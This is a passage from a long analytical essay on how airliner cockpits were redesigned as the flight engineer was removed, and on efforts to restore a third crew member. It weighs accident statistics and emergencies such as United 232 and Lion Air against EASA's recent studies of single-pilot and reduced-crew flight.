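Billings had warned that a simple display can hide a complex system, and more screens do not by themselves solve that problem. Everyone benefits when designers simplify a display by simplifying the machinery behind it, but some subsystems had become much more complex while the pilots' panels became simpler.

One danger is that equipment that compensates for a fault also hides the signs of it. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA review of lessons from airliner cockpits, calls automation "strong and silent" when it can do a great deal but gives little feedback. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control, and the aircraft fell into a dive before the pilot eventually recovered.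 All 747s still carried a flight engineer then, but a third crew member and a full panel of engine and subsystem gauges were not enough to prevent automation from masking the problem, because the crew needed to watch the autopilot.

Showing pilots everything doesn't solve the problem either. Billings noted that pilots always want more information, but that when they are busy and have too much of it, they will ignore some, and no one can predict which. One possibility he raised was a diagram that stays very simple while a subsystem is working and adds detail when something fails.

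He also argued that the right amount of information depends on the person's job. People who control a subsystem need enough to operate it, while those who only supervise the equipment controlling it may need fewer readings. But supervisors have to understand both the equipment and the subsystem to notice when the equipment goes wrong. The engineer's panel was for controlling subsystems directly, so rebuilding it in an MD-11 would show a returning engineer the pumps and generators, but not what the controllers were doing or why.

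Finding such weaknesses before an aircraft enters service remains difficult. Ohio State University's *Reliance on Automated or Complex Flight Deck Systems in Commercial Aircraft*, a project with the FAA that ran from 2022 to 2024, aimed to develop ways to identify design features that could undermine crews when something abnormal happens. More than forty years after the unions criticised the workload test, the FAA was still looking for better ways to evaluate what a crew could cope with.

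### Did the redesign follow the removal?

Much of the redesign came before the flight engineer left, so losing the engineer can't have caused all of it. By 1980, according to McLucas and colleagues, two-crew jets already made up about 24 per cent of the US scheduled fleet and 42 per cent of its passenger departures. According to both Boeing's caption and Rudisill, automation reduced the workload on the later aircraft, which allowed a smaller crew. Better radios had already replaced the radio operator in the same way, and automatic navigation had then replaced the navigator.

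Plans to do without an engineer sometimes began even earlier. Douglas had a two-person mock-up in 1963. Billings credits automation with making two-person crews feasible, but also says Douglas automated so many of the MD-11's subsystems largely because each member of a smaller crew might have more to do.

Boeing evidently believed that the 757 and 767 could accommodate a flight engineer, so their new screens and automation had not made the engineer's side panel impossible. *757/767 Flight Crew Interface* (Hancock, 1981), a Boeing engineer's paper published a month after the Task Force reported, still refers to two-crew and three-crew versions of both aircraft. Boeing also converted some 767s from the three-crew layout to the two-crew one.

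Crew size also doesn't explain how much information the designers hid. The 767 and the A310 were both designed for two pilots, but only one of them had subsystem diagrams. The 747-400 and the MD-11 were also two-pilot aircraft, but Boeing left the response to most failures to the crew, while Douglas gave it to automatic controllers. Later designs dropped some information for reasons unrelated to crew size. The 787, for example, has no gauge for stored hydraulic brake pressure because its brakes are electric.

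The engineer's removal therefore explains less of the redesign than the original claim suggests. It explains why designers removed the seat and side panel, and why they didn't arrange the remaining controls for a third person. Most of the automation helped cause the removal, and the manufacturers' different ideas about what pilots should know explain much of what the new displays left out.

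## Has a flight engineer ever been put back?

Regulators, unions and airlines have several times put a third crew member into an airliner designed for two pilots. How much that person could do depended mainly on whether the cockpit also had an engineer's panel. On the DC-6 and the Boeing 737, the extra crew member had little more than a seat. On the Boeing 767s flown by the Australian airline Ansett, the engineer had a working station for about 15 years.

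These cases are imperfect tests of the claim, which concerns an overseer who leaves and later returns, because the DC-6 and the 737 entered service without an engineer. But the crew members added later faced the same obstacle a returning engineer would, because the cockpit's designers had assumed that nobody else would need to work in it.

### The DC-6's jump seat

Adding an engineer had not always been difficult. Regulators had certified the Boeing 307 for two pilots, but TWA flew it with an engineer from 1940. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces put engineers on the C-54, a military transport with a two-person cockpit, because someone had to make repairs at distant airfields. After the war, airlines bought the aircraft and rearranged the cockpits for two pilots again. In both cases the engineer had work to do, and much of the work on the C-54 was on the ground, where a cockpit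 panel hardly mattered.

The DC-6 had been carrying passengers for a year when the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) adopted the 80,000-pound rule. Of the three types the rule affected, only the DC-6 was already flying without an engineer's station. Lockheed's Constellation had one, and Boeing could easily change the 377's cockpit because the plane had not yet entered service.

American Airlines asked the CAB to exempt the DC-6. The airline argued in its petition that there was "nothing whatever for a flight engineer to do in a DC-6". It said the engineer would have to ride in the centre jump seat, a spare cockpit seat, and would "only get in the way".

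The CAB refused. It held that an engineer could perform important duties even from the jump seat, and it pointed to the value of an extra pair of eyes. Komons, writing in the FAA's staff magazine, noted that this answer ignored the rule's stated purpose, which was to relieve the pilots of mechanical work. An engineer in the jump seat had no access to any dials, buttons or switches. The CAB also declined to specify the engineer's duties, leaving that to the airlines.

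American stood to save money from an exemption, so its description of the job deserves some scepticism. An engineer in the jump seat could presumably read some of the pilots' instruments and speak up about them, but the pilots would still have had to do every task themselves. Of the four things an overseer needs, the DC-6's engineer had a seat and probably the skill, but only part of an interface and no defined authority.

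Komons thought the CAB was being practical, because accepting a lookout in the jump seat spared Douglas and the airlines the considerable expense of fitting a side-facing engineer's station. He gives no figure, but this is some evidence that fully restoring the engineer's role would have been expensive. It also shows how an organisation can meet a requirement for an overseer without restoring much oversight, since the rule called for a person and it was cheaper to put one in a spare seat than to fit a panel as well.

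### The third pilot on the 737

After the FAA certified the 737 for two pilots in December 1967, United Airlines and the pilots' union, ALPA, examined whether a third crew member would help. Their *Crew Complement Evaluation Study* of March 1969 relied on observations by 737 pilots. According to McLucas and colleagues, the study reported that the third crew member identified significantly more traffic, and more missed procedures, than either pilot.

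That is plausible, because someone who is neither flying nor working the radio has more time to look out of the window and notice a skipped checklist item. The 737's third pilot also had no engineer's panel to attend to. The result fits poorly with the manufacturers' later argument that a person in the third seat could see too little of the sky to be useful.

But the comparison was between individuals, and an airline needs to know how much the whole crew misses. Suppose the captain and first officer each spot 40 aircraft over a series of flights and the third pilot spots 60. The third pilot is the best lookout, but adds only five sightings if the other two saw 55 of those 60 between them. The union also had a stake in the answer, and the observers were pilots. Nor does an extra observer guarantee that a crew will avoid a collision. One of the mid-air collisions that McLucas and colleagues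 reviewed involved a DC-9 with a fully qualified captain in the jump seat as well as its two regular pilots.

Federal arbitrators found that two pilots should eventually be able to fly the 737, but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 an arbitration panel required three pilots on United's 737s for the length of the next union contract. Western, Wien and Frontier followed United, and Aloha and Piedmont also carried a third pilot for a time.

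None of this changed the cockpit. The third pilot had to sit in the centre jump seat, which was reserved for FAA inspectors, who could turn up without notice. According to the second part of the FAA magazine's history, airlines could not give the third pilot any duty that the crew's procedures depended on, because on some flights there would be no third pilot to perform it.

Even if Boeing had moved some controls within the third pilot's reach, the two pilots would still have needed to manage without help whenever an inspector boarded. Their training and checklists had to assume a crew of two, so the third pilot remained an extra even with years of experience on the aircraft. A pilot who had flown both the DC-9 and the 737 called the third pilot's position "the most nonproductive job in the aircraft".

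The 1969 study and this pilot's opinion can both be right. A spare person may notice useful things without being necessary to the running of the aircraft. But it is hard to defend a job when its main product is the occasional warning, and the airlines gradually bargained it away:

| Airline | How the 737's third pilot went |
|---|---|
| Aloha | An arbitrator approved two pilots in 1971, citing light traffic and fair weather on its routes |
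| Frontier | Pilots accepted a crew of two in a 1976 contract, after the airline copied Piedmont's approach |
| Piedmont | Pilots accepted a crew of two in return for higher pay and shorter hours |
| Wien | Pilots struck for 21 months from 1977, then accepted a crew of two in 1979 |
| United | Pilots agreed to a crew of two in August 1981 |

Arbitrators justified United's third pilots as a help during the aircraft's introductory period, but the pilots stayed for 11 years after that decision. The aircraft was no longer new for much of that time, but the union still had the power to keep the post in the contract. When that power weakened, the airline could remove the third pilot without changing the cockpit.

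George Jehn, formerly of Eastern Air Lines, told Key.Aero that by the time the Boeing 757 was on order, the policy of Eastern's pilots was that new jets should have a third crew member with "full duties and responsibilities" and an engineer's panel, not just a seat. A panel gives the third pilot tasks that somebody must do on every flight, which makes the post much harder to give up in negotiations. The panel also has to be in the design before the manufacturer starts building.

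### Taking the engineer out of the 767

The flight engineer was put back on the 767. Boeing presented plans for a two-person cockpit in 1980 but intended to equip the first series of aircraft for three. Crew size was still in dispute as those aircraft moved down the assembly line at Everett, near Seattle, according to the trade publication AIN (2026).

Late in July 1981, the FAA gave Boeing permission to proceed with two pilots on the 767. The first delivery was about 11 months away, and 30 aircraft were in production with the original cockpit, some close to leaving the factory and others still bare. The aviation blogger The Flight Detective gives these details in *Why did Boeing make Ansett a special version of the 767*, drawing on a Harvard case study of the 767's production by Garvin, Field and Simpson.

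Dean Thornton, who ran the 767 programme, decided that workers should finish all 30 aircraft with three-person cockpits and then convert them before delivery. This meant installing equipment only to remove it, but it presumably let assembly continue as planned.

*The 767* (Hamilton, 2026), an article for the aviation news site Leeham News, also gives a figure of about 30 conversions. For each one, workers removed the engineer's station, changed the cockpit layout, and installed updated avionics and equipment for monitoring the subsystems. The two pilots needed this monitoring equipment to do the watching that Boeing had planned to give the engineer.

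Manufacturers call this kind of work change incorporation. According to AIN, engineers go through each early aircraft and list the parts to add, remove or exchange so that it matches the certified design. Virtually no two early aircraft are identical, so the engineers can't use one list for the whole batch, and each of the 30 conversions was a slightly different job.

The two-crew and three-crew layouts had much in common. Two Boeing engineers, Klansnic and Dittenberger (1981), reported in *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy* that 75 per cent of the line-replaceable units, the boxes that mechanics can swap between flights, were the same in both. The rest differed, and the figure does not cover the wiring between the boxes. Even so, Boeing was choosing between two layouts of one aircraft that its engineers had already designed.

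The 767 may be only a partial guide to putting an engineer back. Installing a panel can be harder than removing one, because something else may have filled the space it needs. But in 1981 Boeing had plans and suppliers for both cockpits, and a workforce that had just built the three-person version. Adding an engineer's station to a 767 that year would have been far easier than adding one to an aircraft that had only ever existed as a two-pilot design.

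Hamilton describes the switch as among the most costly design decisions made in the middle of an airliner's production, but doesn't give a total. Boeing responded with stricter procedures for late changes, which it later used for the 747-400 and the 777. The airlines still wanted the conversion. United, Delta, American, TWA, Air Canada and China Airlines accepted it, and one customer refused.

### Ansett's flight engineers

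Ansett ordered five 767s in March 1980, part of a 21-aircraft purchase worth about $600 million. Australian Aviation's *The 767 Comes to Australia* records that Ansett was the only airline to order the 767 with a three-crew flight deck. Services began in June 1983.

Union pressure was the main reason, according to Flight International. The Flight Detective adds that Sir Peter Abeles, who ran Ansett in the 1980s, made a deal to keep the engineers. It probably helped that the new Airbus at TAA, Ansett's domestic competitor, had also arrived with three crew places, as Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* noted. United's pilots gave up their third seat when rivals were flying without one, but Ansett at first had no such rival at home.

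Accounts differ on where the engineer's station came from. The Flight Detective reports that Boeing converted Ansett's cockpits to the two-pilot design and then moved parts of the overhead panel to the side to make a station. On this account, Boeing did put the engineer back. Hamilton writes that Ansett took the aircraft in its original three-crew configuration, which would mean that the engineer's position was never removed.

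When Ansett placed its order in March 1980, Boeing still expected to build the first 767s for a crew of three, so the airline probably ordered what was then the normal layout and declined to give it up. This suggests some continuity but doesn't settle how Boeing built the panel. Either way, Ansett's engineers worked for years at a proper station on a type that every other airline flew with two people. They could operate the subsystems, unlike the DC-6's engineer or the 737's third pilot.

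Ansett also had little difficulty finding flight engineers. It already flew Boeing 727s, which needed them, and it bought four more in the same order as the 767s. The engineers needed training on the 767's screens and automatic equipment, but the airline already had people doing the job.

### What the third seat cost Ansett

The arrangement cost an estimated A$3.5 million a year, or US$2.6 million at the exchange rate Flight International used. That came to A$700,000 (about US$520,000) a year for each of the five aircraft with an engineer's station.

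This is more than twice the $200,000 per jet estimated for US airlines in 1981. Some of the difference is inflation, and the two estimates may not cover the same things. The Australian figure is still believable. If Ansett needed about four engineers per aircraft, as the US estimate assumed, the figure comes to A$175,000 per engineer, including training and other costs on top of pay. Over the 15 years from 1983 to 1998, A$3.5 million a year would total A$52.5 million, although the cost was presumably lower in the early years.

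All of this is what Ansett paid to keep engineers flying. It doesn't include the cost of putting a person back, or whatever Boeing charged for a special cockpit. The distinction matters for anyone using Ansett to judge whether putting a person back is expensive. Installing the panel was a one-time expense, while the engineers' salaries gave managers a reason to reconsider every year.

In 1994, Ansett acquired a sixth 767, this one from the British airline Monarch. It had the standard two-pilot cockpit, and another like it was due to follow. Ansett therefore had to give its pilots "differences training" so they could fly both layouts.

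On most of Ansett's 767s, the engineer would deal with a failed generator, but on the aircraft from Monarch the pilots had to do it themselves. Some controls were also in different places. Pilots who alternated between the two cockpits had to remember on each flight which tasks were theirs, and they were most likely to follow the wrong habit when they were busy dealing with a problem.

Boeing knew crew size mattered when it planned the 757 and 767. It wanted pilots to be able to fly either type on one qualification, but Hancock limited this to aircraft with the same number of crew. A pilot could move more easily from a two-crew 757 to a two-crew 767 than between the two-crew and three-crew 767s. Ansett had ended up with this awkward split in a fleet of six aircraft.

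The airline could have made the fleet uniform by fitting engineers' stations to the newly added aircraft, but it would have had to pay for the installation and for more engineers. Converting the five older aircraft to two-pilot operation would end both the extra training and the A$3.5 million. It chose to convert them, and according to The Flight Detective, the conversions were completed in February, March and June 1998.

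Ansett had kept this option open from the beginning. When the aircraft arrived in 1983, Australian Aviation noted that the cockpits could "be readily reconfigured" for two if the airline ever sold them. This adaptability made an engineer's station possible and protected the aircraft's resale value, but it eventually made the engineers easier to remove. There had also been a fight at Ansett over adding an engineer to the Airbus A320, but none was added.

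### Possible, but only under pressure

Ansett's 767s rule out the strongest claim, that a flight engineer can never be put back. They are a direct counterexample if Boeing put the engineer's station back into a two-pilot cockpit. Even if Boeing kept the original station, the 767s show that an aircraft could still support a flight engineer after its manufacturer and nearly all its customers had settled on two pilots.

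The evidence on cost is thinner, but it suggests that a full return is expensive. The CAB avoided one on the DC-6, and Boeing found even the opposite conversion of the 767 a major undertaking. There is no price for installing an engineer's station in a finished two-pilot airliner, so it can't be compared with the cost of keeping one available. When a full return looked expensive, the usual response was to imitate it with something cheaper.

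The evidence best supports the view that a flight engineer's return is unlikely. In 1940 TWA added an engineer simply because the pilots had too much to do. After that, the pressure to carry a third crew member came from a regulator or a union, and the position lasted only as long as someone had the power to insist on it. Ansett's engineers needed that power too, but they also needed a cockpit with room for a side panel and equipment that Boeing could rearrange. On the 737, bargaining alone had only got the third pilot a place in the jump seat.

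All these conditions depended on timing. In 1981 the three-person 767 was still a current design, and Ansett still had engineers who could fly in it and a union that would fight for them. An airline that wanted an engineer 20 years later would have had to find a flight engineer's panel, people who could use it and someone with a reason to ask for it.

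## Did losing the third crew member make flying less safe?

Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since 1981, and the jets with the lowest rates all have two-person crews. Airlines therefore lacked the strong reason to bring back flight engineers that a rise in accidents would have given them. But aircraft, warning systems and training improved over the same years, so we can't tell from the fall in accidents whether a third crew member would have made those jets even safer.

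### Accident rates since 1981

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides commercial jets into four generations and gives ten-year average accident rates for each. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it too badly to be worth repairing.

| Generation | Examples | Usual crew | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
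|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | 707, DC-8 | Mostly three or more | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | 727, DC-10, DC-9, early 737 | Three or two | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | 757, 767, 747-400, MD-11 | Two | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | A320, 777, 787, A350 | Two | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The flight engineer disappeared roughly between Airbus's second and third generations of aircraft, although Airbus does not classify aircraft by crew size. The fatal accident rate is almost nine-tenths lower for the third generation than for the second. The third generation also introduced electronic displays, computers that manage the route, and alarms that warn of high ground, and these alarms would have helped a crew of three too. Airbus credits the new equipment with an 87 per cent fall in the rate of fatal accidents in which pilots flew a controllable aircraft into land, water or an obstacle.

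The fatal accident rate fell by about another 70 per cent between the third and fourth generations. Both have two-person crews, so changes other than crew size can evidently make flying much safer. Airbus points to flight computers that stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, and to better regulation, training and safety culture. In the 1980s, airlines also began routinely training crews to question one another and share work under pressure. Two-person crews therefore had help that most three-person crews of the 1970s lacked.

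The figures for the generations also cover different periods, because Airbus shows a generation's rate only for years in which that generation made more than a million flights. Airbus has an interest in the comparison too, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Aircraft of similar age make a fairer test. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives hull-loss rates for each type over its whole life. The three-crew 727 had 1.25 hull losses per million departures, the two-crew DC-9 had 1.45, and the first 737s, which mostly flew with two, had 1.76. With roughly a hundred losses for each type, chance could easily explain the gap between the 727 and the DC-9, but probably not the gap between the 727 and the 737. The rates for fatal hull losses are closer, at 0.72, 0.77 and 0.87, and chance could explain all the differences.

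The DC-10 and its two-crew successor, the MD-11, show a similar pattern, with 2.98 and 3.41 hull losses per million departures respectively. But the MD-11's rate is based on only eleven losses, and Boeing's total for the DC-10 includes the MD-10, a DC-10 converted to a two-person cockpit.

These comparisons mildly favour the third crew member. But a type's record also depends on which airlines flew it, where, and for how long. In December 2025 Boeing's list gained a 46-year-old 727 freighter whose landing gear failed in Colombia. A month earlier, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 came off the wing during take-off, an accident that a third crew member could hardly have prevented. The two-crew 757 and 767 have rates well below the 727's, at 0.28 and 0.55.

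A modest safety benefit from a third crew member would be almost impossible to detect in such figures. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, so at Airbus's rate they would have slightly under one fatal accident a year. If a third crew member prevented one in ten of these accidents, that would be about one every twelve years. The Task Force couldn't tell the safety records of two- and three-person crews apart in 1981, when it had far more accidents to count.

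### Extra people in emergencies

Accident investigations can show how an extra crew member helps, but not how often. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, burst over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The flight engineer, Dudley Dvorak, saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces and could steer only by varying the power of the two remaining engines.

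Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help. The captain asked him to work the throttles, which he did with both hands while the pilots kept trying the controls. Dvorak spoke to the airline's maintenance staff by radio, and shortly before landing he gave Fitch the engineer's seat. The aircraft broke up on the runway at Sioux City, but more than 180 of the 296 people aboard survived. The NTSB thought the crew had done far better than anyone could reasonably have expected. The engineer's panel had shown what was wrong but provided no way to fix it, and the flight benefited more from having extra people who knew the aircraft.

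Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that left Singapore on 4 November 2010, had five pilots in the cockpit. Two were captains there to carry out or supervise a check on the crew. An engine burst, and fragments tore through the wing. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures on the screens. During that time, the second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage, and the extra pilots helped to check the crew's work and calculate that the aircraft could stop on the runway with 100 metres to spare.

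Some of the procedures called for transferring fuel, but the crew sensibly decided against it because they doubted the integrity of the damaged fuel system. None of the 469 people aboard was hurt. Two pilots might have managed the same landing, since the aircraft remained controllable and there was time, but they would have had to do all this work themselves.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX took off from Bali with a faulty sensor. The sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft's manuals did not mention this system. A third pilot, qualified to fly that type of aircraft, was riding in the cockpit. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that this pilot had diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to stop it. According to Indonesia's accident report, the captain switched off the electric trim motor, which ended the nose-down movements, and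 the flight continued to Jakarta.

The next morning the same aircraft took off with a different crew of two, who met the same fault and did not switch off the motor. All 189 people aboard died. This suggests that the third pilot made the difference but doesn't prove it, because the two crews differed in other ways. The first captain might have tried the switches without the third pilot. The first crew's maintenance entry also didn't mention the switches that had saved them, so the next crew couldn't learn the remedy from it.

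Flight engineers did not prevent two well-known accidents of the 1970s. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, were approaching Miami when a light failed to confirm that the nose wheel was down. The captain sent the engineer into the compartment below the cockpit to check the wheel, and an airline maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit followed. The pilots were busy with the light, and nobody noticed that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. A chime sounded from a speaker at the engineer's station as the aircraft began to sink, but the engineer wasn't there. About 100 of the 176 people aboard died.

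The other was United 173, whose engineer reported the falling fuel but couldn't get the captain to land in time.

Air Transat Flight 236 is the best case for keeping a flight engineer. On the night of 24 August 2001, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic with two pilots when a pipe on the right engine began to leak fuel. The aircraft automatically moved fuel from a tank in the tail to the wing tanks, which replaced part of the loss on the leaking side. According to Portugal's accident investigators, this delayed the warning that the fuel in the wings was out of balance. The automatic transfer therefore helped hide the leak, but the total fuel aboard was still on display and was falling too fast.

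When the warning came, the pilots opened the crossfeed valve to feed the right engine from the left tank, which sent fuel from that tank out through the leak. The written procedure for an imbalance warned against this if a leak was possible, but they worked from memory. Both engines eventually stopped, but the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores and everyone survived.

An engineer who compared fuel burned with fuel remaining throughout the flight might have caught the leak earlier. But an engineer can mishandle a fuel imbalance, as the crew of the UPS 727 did in 1996. Air Transat's pilots had most of the information an engineer would have needed, but they lacked training in fuel leaks and had no third person free to question the first explanation.

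The table applies the four requirements for re-entry to the people who helped, or might have.

| Flight | Interface | Habitability | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United 232: Fitch | The pilots' throttles and instruments | Space between the pilots, then the engineer's seat | DC-10 instructor | The captain handed over the throttles |
| Qantas 32: extra pilots | The crew's screens and landing calculator | Spare seats and time to work | Qualified A380 pilots | They advised; the captain decided |
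| Lion Air, 28 October: third pilot | A view of the pilots' instruments | A spare cockpit seat | Qualified on the 737 MAX | Advice only |
| Eastern 401: engineer | A full panel, out of reach below the cockpit | A seat, left empty | Trained for the wheel problem | The captain had sent the engineer below |
| United 173: engineer | Working fuel gauges | A proper station | Uncertain grasp of the time left | Advice only |
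| Air Transat 236: two pilots | Fuel quantities, but no leak warning | Normal | No training in fuel leaks | Full |

Fitch and the extra pilots on the Qantas and Lion Air flights had no panels of their own. They used or watched the pilots' controls, and captains were willing to listen to them. In an unfamiliar emergency, advice from someone in an observer seat can evidently help a great deal. But Fitch and the others were all qualified on the aircraft they were helping to fly. Someone who had last worked in a cockpit ten years earlier would have had much less to offer from the same seat.

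### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed reducing crews further. On long flights, airlines carry at least one extra pilot so that the crew can take turns to rest. Under extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would handle the whole flight, and one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. A more distant proposal, single-pilot operations, would have only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

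The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator trials. They then went through a long list of situations, from a thunderstorm to a fuel leak, and asked what would change if only one pilot was awake and in the cockpit.

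In June 2025, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that it was not currently possible to show that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. Their trials used existing cockpits, and manufacturers had not given them details of some of the planned equipment, so the result does not prove that the idea is dangerous. But manufacturers have to show that a lone pilot would be safe enough, and they have not yet done so.

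### Waking the second pilot

The resting pilot's return is a form of re-entry under nearly ideal conditions. The seat, displays and controls are still there. The pilot is fully qualified, flew the same aircraft a few hours ago, and may be the captain. Even so, the return can take longer than an emergency allows.

The main obstacle is sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. Rutten and colleagues cite evidence that it can last up to 35 minutes. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before taking control. The new proposal involves rest periods of 120 to 150 minutes, after which the pilot would have to recover and learn what had happened before sharing decisions again.

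Some failures would leave a sleeping pilot almost no time to respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer think and act usefully. In that time, the pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask. The study assumes that the aircraft would start an emergency descent by itself, but the pilot would still have to put on the mask.

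*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a trial of what happens when the pilot flying needs help from the resting pilot. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich, one in which a passenger became increasingly ill off Portugal and one in which two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland. The captain always played the resting pilot and waited outside the simulator. The captain returned about two minutes after the first officer called for help, but was not supposed to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

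Captains broke the rule and started to help before the fixed wait was over in five of the nine medical emergencies and six of the nine hydraulic failures. Pilots found the wait artificial, although some first officers were glad that the captain didn't distract them while they dealt with the failure.

First officers also had trouble with the wait, since a lone pilot must either decide without a second opinion or lose time. In eight of the 18 runs they changed course for another airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and crews later revised four of those decisions. One first officer chose Lisbon after missing a notice that the runway was closed in the direction that suited the wind, and realised his mistake while explaining the choice to the captain. Another put off a decision during the hydraulic failure and kept flying towards Iceland, which left the British airports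 further behind.

The A350's displays made the captains' return much easier. They could call up past warnings, a diagram of the hydraulic system and a page listing the consequences of the failures. Most said they understood the situation quickly. They rated their own awareness no lower than the first officers rated theirs, although the ratings varied widely. Some still lacked a history of what the first officer had done, and one suggested adding a summary box to the returning pilot's screen. Pilots thought the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older A320 or A330.

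But the captains had not slept. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial in an A320 simulator, in which the resting pilots slept in their cockpit seats. Crews arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. For three of the five crews, controllers announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, which meant waking the sleeper. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. In the two crews with sleep measurements, the sleeper had been awake for about four minutes.

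These three crews carried out the urgent actions about as quickly as the other two, whose resting pilots had been awake for an hour when the fire started. But the airport closure had given all three crews a few minutes' warning, and five crews are far too few to show that sleep inertia makes no difference. It is also worrying that one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his colleague did both jobs.

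Four of the five pilots left awake reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly dozed off. They kept still and made fewer calls to avoid waking their colleague. One said that after the airport closed he had worked more slowly to give the other pilot time to wake up. So an absent person can affect the work before coming back, because whoever stays adjusts to the absence.

### Cross-checks, collapse and toilet breaks

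Two pilots in a cockpit check each other's actions. During the A350 trial, one first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after a hydraulic failure and noticed only because a warning sounded. But equipment can't detect every error of judgement, such as a poor choice of airport. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the second pilot's checks.

A pilot flying alone might also fall ill without anyone noticing. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and sometimes as long as four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Cameras and other sensors cannot yet do as well. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

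*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US data from the NTSB for 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all of them on flights with one pilot. Many charter flights used small aircraft that differed greatly from airliners, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot alone. It still suggests that pilots should not fly alone without something that can take over.

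The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average, which is shorter than the 150 minutes tested in the trials. Illness or menstruation can make the need more frequent and harder to predict. Simons, Maher and colleagues point out in *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025) that an unscheduled visit would force the resting pilot to take over. If it couldn't wait, one pilot would be out of action while the other was still groggy. They consider nappies, urine collectors and special diets, and judge none of them acceptable or feasible. The A320 crews thought the toilet problem might be harder to solve than fatigue.

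### Where the proposal stands

EASA had once sounded more hopeful. Its executive director at the time, Patrick Ky, told reporters that rules allowing one pilot during parts of a flight could come "quite soon", according to FlightGlobal. Dubois, in the aviation news column *Daily Memo*, called the 2025 report a change of heart.

In its summary of the study, EASA says manufacturers need to develop new cockpit technology, and researchers need to do more work, before anyone explores whether smaller crews are feasible. It currently plans to introduce that technology in cockpits that still have two pilots. A "smart cockpit" might monitor the pilots' alertness, detect when one is incapacitated and take over some of their work. EASA would consider using it to support a smaller crew only after data from normal two-pilot flights had shown that it improved safety.

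EASA's plan is more cautious than the way airlines removed the flight engineer. Most airlines introduced the 767's new automation and its two-person crew at the same time, so they had no period in which an engineer worked beside the equipment and could report what it missed. Under EASA's plan, the second pilot would have that period. The plan could also make the second pilot easier to remove later, if the equipment works well and the remaining benefit of a second pilot is too small to show up in accident rates.

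The law would not be a large obstacle to flying airliners with one pilot. Rutten and colleagues explain that the European design standard, like the American one, does not specify the number of crew. A separate operating rule requires two pilots on large airliners. If regulators changed that rule, a manufacturer could in principle seek approval for one pilot through the same kind of workload test that allowed a crew of two to replace a crew of three.

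Pilots' unions oppose the change, as they did in 1981. In August 2025, the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) submitted a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to the UN's aviation agency. The paper argues that the proposal is about labour costs and solves no safety problem. It adds that new pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight, a point the A320 crews also made. The federations have jobs to protect, but if they are right, flying alone would gradually weaken the skill that a returning pilot depends on.

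The savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expect few economic benefits unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and found no sign that regulators intend to. Manufacturers may be planning for the longer term. Airbus forecast in 2026 that airlines would need 633,000 new pilots over two decades, which would make it attractive to have aircraft that need fewer pilots.

Airbus is still pursuing single-pilot flight, according to the American pilots' union. AVweb's *Airbus Proposes Flight Deck Potty For Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, by the union's account, the company wants to install a toilet behind the captain's seat so that a lone pilot doesn't have to wake a colleague. Airbus reportedly hopes to test this on an A350 by 2027 and to have single-pilot freighters within five years. If it builds that cockpit, a manufacturer will again have designed for a smaller crew before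 a regulator has approved one.

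## What happens when ships, cars and computers are built with no place for people?

An airliner built for two pilots must keep them alive and within reach of the controls, however much of their work its designers automate. Even the 747-400 and the MD-11 therefore had switches for the pilots to work by hand. Designers of some ships, cars and data centres have planned for far fewer people than the work used to need, or for none. People who want to return to such a machine may find that it has no room for them. But leaving people out can also make a machine smaller, cheaper or more reliable, and those gains have to be weighed against the difficulty of bringing people back.

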